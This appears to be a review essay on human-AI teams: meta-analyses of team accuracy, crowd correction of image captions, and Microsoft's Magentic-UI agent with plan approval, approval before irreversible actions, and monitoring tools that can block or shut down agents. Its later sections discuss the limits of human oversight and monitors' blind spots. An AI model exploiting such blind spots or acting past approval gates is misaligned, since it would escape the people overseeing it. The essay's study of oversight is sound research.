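Shi and colleagues found a similar effect with much stronger models in their study of AI safety questions. In one condition, raters saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short argument. The alternatives were meant to help raters reject a wrong favourite. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong, raters' accuracy was 20.6% with this help and 36.7% without it. On questions it got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. Overall accuracy hardly changed, even though raters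 corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors, which a human-AI team needs them to do. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed.

### The average over many experiments

The most influential estimate of how human-AI teams perform comes from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024). It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its measure, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

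| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Team against humans alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of human or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human was stronger | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significant) |

AI advice usually helped people, but on average a person with AI advice did worse than the stronger of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than the stronger one when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI. In one study included in the analysis, people classified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%.

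Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Skill may also matter for a simpler reason. A person who gets wrong nearly everything the AI gets wrong, and more besides, can correct few of the AI's errors.

The results varied greatly between experiments, so −0.23 does not reliably predict how any particular team will perform. More than 95% of the systems involved AI-advised decision making, in which a person makes the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the human and the AI in advance. The analysis therefore provides little evidence about systems in which the machine determines when to ask for human input.

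Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, and only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the right answers in any condition. When the AI's advice came with explanations, people working with the AI on average outperformed the better of the human or AI alone if they got this feedback (an effect of +0.30), and did worse if they didn't (−0.31).

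This objection is reasonable, and CAJA supports it, since workers there learned Marvin's weaknesses from the outcome of each round. But the +0.30 comes from only 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that none of the studies varied feedback experimentally.

The beer-review experiment also suggests that explanations deserve little of the credit, because its participants got feedback on every item and did just as well without explanations. Such feedback is often unavailable outside the laboratory. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail, for example, never learns whether that person would have reoffended if released.

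### When the AI is stronger than the person

Most of those experiments predate today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeat the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. As of October 2026, it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than humans alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of human or AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without outliers. Teams did better when the human and AI handled different parts of a task, although this too is only a correlation.

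A trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), described in the review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), shows how large the loss can be. Doctors working on diagnostic cases had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, so access to the model barely helped them. GPT-4, now an old model, scored 92% on its own.

A weaker human can still improve a team. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people who could answer only slightly more than a third of the questions on their own worked with considerably stronger AI systems. The teams got 81.7% right, whereas picking the best AI on the team separately for each question would have got about three quarters right. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses. This is an impressive exception to the average result, though two AI answers gave people more information than a single recommendation would.

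One explanation for the usual losses is that people count the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor starts at even odds that a bone is fractured, and a blurred X-ray raises the probability to 75%. If an AI reads the same image and agrees for the same reasons, the doctor has learned nothing and should stay at 75%. A doctor who treats the AI's reading as independent evidence will go up to 90%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* analyzes what happens when a person makes this mistake. When human and AI evidence overlaps a lot, the team can beat both members only if the AI is strong enough to be useful but not so strong that it would do better alone. More overlap narrows this range. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) places GPT-4o above the range, where the AI alone beats the team, and the weaker Llama-3.1-8b at the edge of the range.

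When human and AI judgements are made separately and combined statistically, no one has to weigh the machine's advice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of humans and AI models did better than either doctors or AI alone, because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. But this method works only if the errors differ in the right way. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models did not naturally meet that condition on a range of forecasting tasks, and that prompting them to make different errors from people had little effect.

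## People correcting AI systems, from image captions to AI agents

When a person overrides an AI's bad recommendation, that decision improves, but the AI doesn't change and can repeat the mistake. Kamar has also worked on ways for people to find out why a system fails and to repair its output, first with image captions and more recently with AI agents.

### Finding the part to fix

Many AI systems are chains of separate parts, and a mistake in the final output could have started in any of them. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues developed a way to work out which part is most worth improving. Besmira Nushi of ETH Zurich began the research as an intern at Microsoft.

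They tried it on a system that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector chooses words for what is in the picture from a vocabulary of 1,000. A language model turns those words into 500 possible captions without using the picture. A reranker then picks the caption that best matches the picture.

The method has four steps:

1. Crowd workers rate the system's captions.
2. Workers repair one part's output by hand, for example by deleting a kite from the detector's list when the picture shows an umbrella.
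3. The system runs again with the repaired output in place of the original.
4. Workers rate the new captions.

The change in ratings shows how much a better version of that part would help before anyone builds one. Nushi and colleagues used this method on 1,000 images.

| Part repaired | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
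| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The reranker mattered more than the detector, contrary to what the system's designers had expected. The language model can undo the benefit of a repair to the detector, but the reranker comes last, so no later component can interfere with its repairs.

One picture showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Removing the wrong words from the list made the caption worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. When workers corrected the detector's verbs across all 1,000 images, the share of satisfactory captions also fell, from 57.8% to 57.1%. A developer who tested only the detector would have counted both corrections as improvements.

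The gains in the table are upper limits, because a person choosing the best of ten captions is a much better reranker than anyone could have built in 2017. The method also doesn't estimate how hard each improvement would be to make. But the full set of repairs cost only $1,850, which is very little to spend to learn that a development team has the wrong priority.

The method requires that the system have separable parts with clear inputs and outputs, and that people be able to read what passes between them. A single large model that goes straight from picture to caption meets neither requirement, since it has no word list for a worker to correct.

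### Correcting captions before anyone sees them

Those repairs were experiments meant to help the designers. In *Complementing the Execution of AI Systems with Human Computation*, Kamar and Manikonda (2017) used the same captioning system to study correction during normal operation, with workers checking each caption before it reached the user.

Several workers first judge whether the machine's caption is satisfactory. Those who say no fix it, and those who say yes have to rephrase it. Both answers take equal work, so workers can't save effort by approving a bad caption. If enough workers approve, the user gets the machine's caption. Otherwise, other workers write new captions without seeing the machine's, another group rates all the human versions, and the user gets the best one.

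Each check cost 1 cent, a fix or rephrasing 4 cents more, and a new caption 8 cents. An optimisation program chose how many workers to use at each stage, and how much agreement to require, by maximising

net utility = (chance of a satisfactory caption × its value) − payments to workers

Machine captions that workers had fixed or rephrased got better ratings than captions people wrote from scratch, and both got better ratings than the unedited machine captions. Even a flawed machine draft seems to have helped people write better captions for less money. Kamar and Manikonda suggest that editing is easier than writing, or that the draft shows workers what kind of sentence to write.

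With a satisfactory caption valued at $6, the net utility of the combined system was up to 1.5 times that of the machine alone, and also higher than that of a process in which people wrote all the captions. The advantage was smaller at lower values. At these rates, even the most elaborate version of the process costs $1.15 per image, so the $6 figure assumes that human help is cheap relative to the value of a good caption. The researchers replayed stored answers from workers, so they didn't measure how long a blind user would wait for a corrected caption.

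Kamar and Manikonda also simulated a better captioning system by removing the images with the worst captions. The optimised process then spent less on people, while quality stayed about the same. They saw this as a possible route to gradual automation, with people doing less as the system improves.

Workers' verdicts could also help the system assess its own captions. The researchers trained a model on verdicts about 10,000 captions to predict whether a given person would be satisfied with a caption. Another worker's opinion predicted this better, until the model also received information about how that person had rated other captions. People disagree about what makes a good caption, so a system needs information about the user to fully assess its own work.

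A system that requests help only when it is unsure will never request it for its blind spots, the errors it makes with high confidence. In a talk at MIT around 2017, Kamar reused the 2016 paper's title with a new subtitle, *Discovering Blind Spots of AI*, and argued that algorithms and human feedback together could reveal where AI systems go wrong. A 2018 Microsoft Research podcast gives the simple example of a model trained only on white cats and black dogs, which may call a black cat a dog. Kamar's more serious example was face recognition that fails on dark-skinned people because the training data included too few of them. Under this agenda, people answer a system's requests for help and also look for failures it cannot flag.

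### Agents that share control

Kamar's lab, AI Frontiers, later applied human correction to AI agents. Langford (2026) recalls in *The End of AI Frontiers* helping to organise the lab within Microsoft Research in 2023 and says it had about 50 people.

The lab's best-known product is AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for building teams of agents. Kamar described the idea in a December 2024 interview with Tech Brew, *Microsoft researcher on the future of AI agents*. One agent, the orchestrator, divides a problem into steps and gives each step to an agent with the right abilities. The lab used AutoGen to build Magentic-One, a team of agents that works without human help, and then adapted it into Magentic-UI, in which a person works with the agents. Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* page also lists Fara, a family of models for operating a computer, and Magentic Marketplace.

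In September 2026, Microsoft moved AI Frontiers from Microsoft Research to Microsoft AI. According to its page, the lab will continue its research on agents there. Langford, who has left, considers the lab "over" and suggests, without naming Kamar, that the other founding leaders reached a similar conclusion. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) reported that the lab's page listed her as director.

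*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that most directly continues Kamar's earlier work, and she is one of the paper's 20 authors. Suppose an employee asks Magentic-UI to book tomorrow's shuttle to work. The orchestrator writes a plan in plain English and doesn't act until the employee accepts it, so she can correct the pick-up point first. While the agent works, she can pause it, take over the browser to choose a different seat, and hand control back. The agent can ask her for help if it gets stuck. Afterwards, she can review its steps to check that it booked the right shuttle.

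The system also asks for approval before actions that may be impossible to undo. Developers decide in advance that some types of action, such as scrolling, never need approval and that others, such as uploading a file, always do. Clicking a button can have many different effects, so a language model judges each click separately.

Magentic-UI's rule for asking the user for help is much cruder than CrowdSynth's calculation of whether another vote was worth collecting. It is a short paragraph of instructions telling the orchestrator to try the other agents before asking the user. Mozannar and colleagues settled on the wording through informal testing, because they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile in a long task. The agents that Trinh and colleagues tested often guessed when they should have asked, and an instruction to ask as little as possible could make that worse.

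### What the tests measured

The researchers measured the effect of help on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require searching the web, reading files and running code. They used language models to simulate two kinds of user. One was a stronger model than the agents used, and the other was the same model but was given notes on how a person had solved each question.

| Magentic-UI's helper | Correct answers |
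|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| Stronger model | 42.6% |
| Same model, with solution notes | 51.9% |

With the better-informed helper, the agents asked for help on only 10% of the questions, and Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even light human feedback could improve performance a lot. But the agents got more help than this, because the helper also commented on plans before work began and supplied the final answer itself on 18% of the questions.

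The researchers call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since a real user can step in at any time. That seems too confident, because a real user may be busy elsewhere and rarely has notes on the solution.

A different problem with the stronger helper is that the same model could simply have run the agents. When the researchers tried this, Magentic-UI scored 42.5% with no user, almost exactly what the weaker agents scored with the stronger model's help. The match is partly luck, because the 42.5% comes from a different set of GAIA questions. By July 2025 the best autonomous systems had reached about 80% on that set, and people score about 92%. The experiment shows that a well-informed helper can substantially improve a weak agent's results. It doesn't show complementary performance, because the team still scored far below people working alone, although it might save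 them a good deal of work.

In a smaller study with real people, twelve participants used Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare aquarium ticket prices, all at the same time. They liked editing the plans, mostly because they could add their own preferences. Several thought approving an item for a shopping cart was a waste of time, but they wanted to be asked before a payment.

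Participants checked the agent's work unevenly. One read the code and every screenshot. Another noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it". A third got five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough, which may well be reasonable when so little is at stake. The study was qualitative and didn't count how many errors people caught, so it can't show whether these opportunities to step in made the results more accurate.

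### How Kamar's public views changed

In the workshop paper *Hybrid Intelligence and the Future of Work*, Kamar (2016) wrote that machines were still a long way from holding a natural conversation or planning a trip. That was a fair description in 2016, but in late 2026 chatbots routinely do both, and agents also shop. In *‘Agents are very harsh customers’*, Bishop (2026) reported that Amazon was blocking Meta's Muse agent from buying on its site, which suggests that the agent could otherwise shop there.

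In the 2018 podcast, Kamar argued for human involvement on the grounds that people and machines have different strengths. She said machines were good at recognising patterns and working at scale, while people had common sense, creativity and the ability to learn from a few examples. For tasks like computer vision, she called humans "the real deal" and wanted them to teach the machines. She also thought the field was very far from general artificial intelligence.

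Kamar made her strongest version of the claim in an interview from around the same time (Halmi, *Role Models in AI*). She predicted that humans and machines together would be more effective and reliable than either alone. According to the interview's introduction, she also thought important tasks were unlikely ever to be fully automated. Her prediction was too strong as a general rule, because the average team in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis did worse than its better member.

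By December 2024, Kamar's argument for human oversight had become more conditional on how well AI systems performed. She told Tech Brew that the best agents could reliably do 30% to 35% of the tasks her lab gave them, compared with about 85% for a person. Until AI systems reached "almost a perfect performance level", she said, human control was "paramount", and people had to oversee the systems, understand how they work and correct them. She also wanted agents to remember corrections so that users wouldn't have to repeat them.

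So the person had gone from teaching machines, using abilities they lacked, to supervising machines that weren't yet reliable enough. The supervisor role is easier to defend while AI is progressing quickly, but it could end once machines become reliable. The Magentic-UI paper, which presents the shared view of its 20 authors, argues that even with much better agents, people should stay involved to preserve their own agency and settle ambiguities that nobody foresaw.

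### Whether people can check the work

People can correct an AI system only if they can tell when it has gone wrong, and one objection is that agents work too fast for that. In Magentic-UI's benchmark runs, the agent typically did something every five seconds, so a user with three tasks running would have to follow about 36 events a minute. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that people's ability to oversee many agents is the main limit on running them in parallel. One of their participants said that watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

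Expertise is a harder problem than speed. Anyone can see that a caption about a person doesn't fit a picture of a teddy bear, but most people can't tell whether a contract or a large program contains a serious mistake, however long they look. Even specialists may fall behind. *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and Kamar's co-author on CrowdSynth, warned that people are struggling to keep up with AI and that the window for understanding it is narrowing.

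The usual reply is that people can approve the plan and the few actions that are hard to undo, and leave software to watch the rest. Microsoft now sells businesses tools based on this idea. *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) describes features that assess each agent's risk and can block it from making changes, require a person to intervene, or shut it down. This deals reasonably well with speed. But the software can call someone only if it recognises that an action is risky, so it can have blind spots of its own, and the person it calls may still be unable to judge an expert's work.

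However capable an agent is, people know things it doesn't, so they can correct it even when it is better at the task. A traveller can reject a plan with an overnight flight without knowing how to search for fares, because the choice depends on what she wants. The participants who edited plans to add their preferences were already overseeing the agent in this way. This kind of oversight covers only part of what can go wrong. Someone who asks an agent to prepare her tax return can tell it which risks she is willing to take, but she still needs an accountant, or another reliable check, to find out whether the figures are right.
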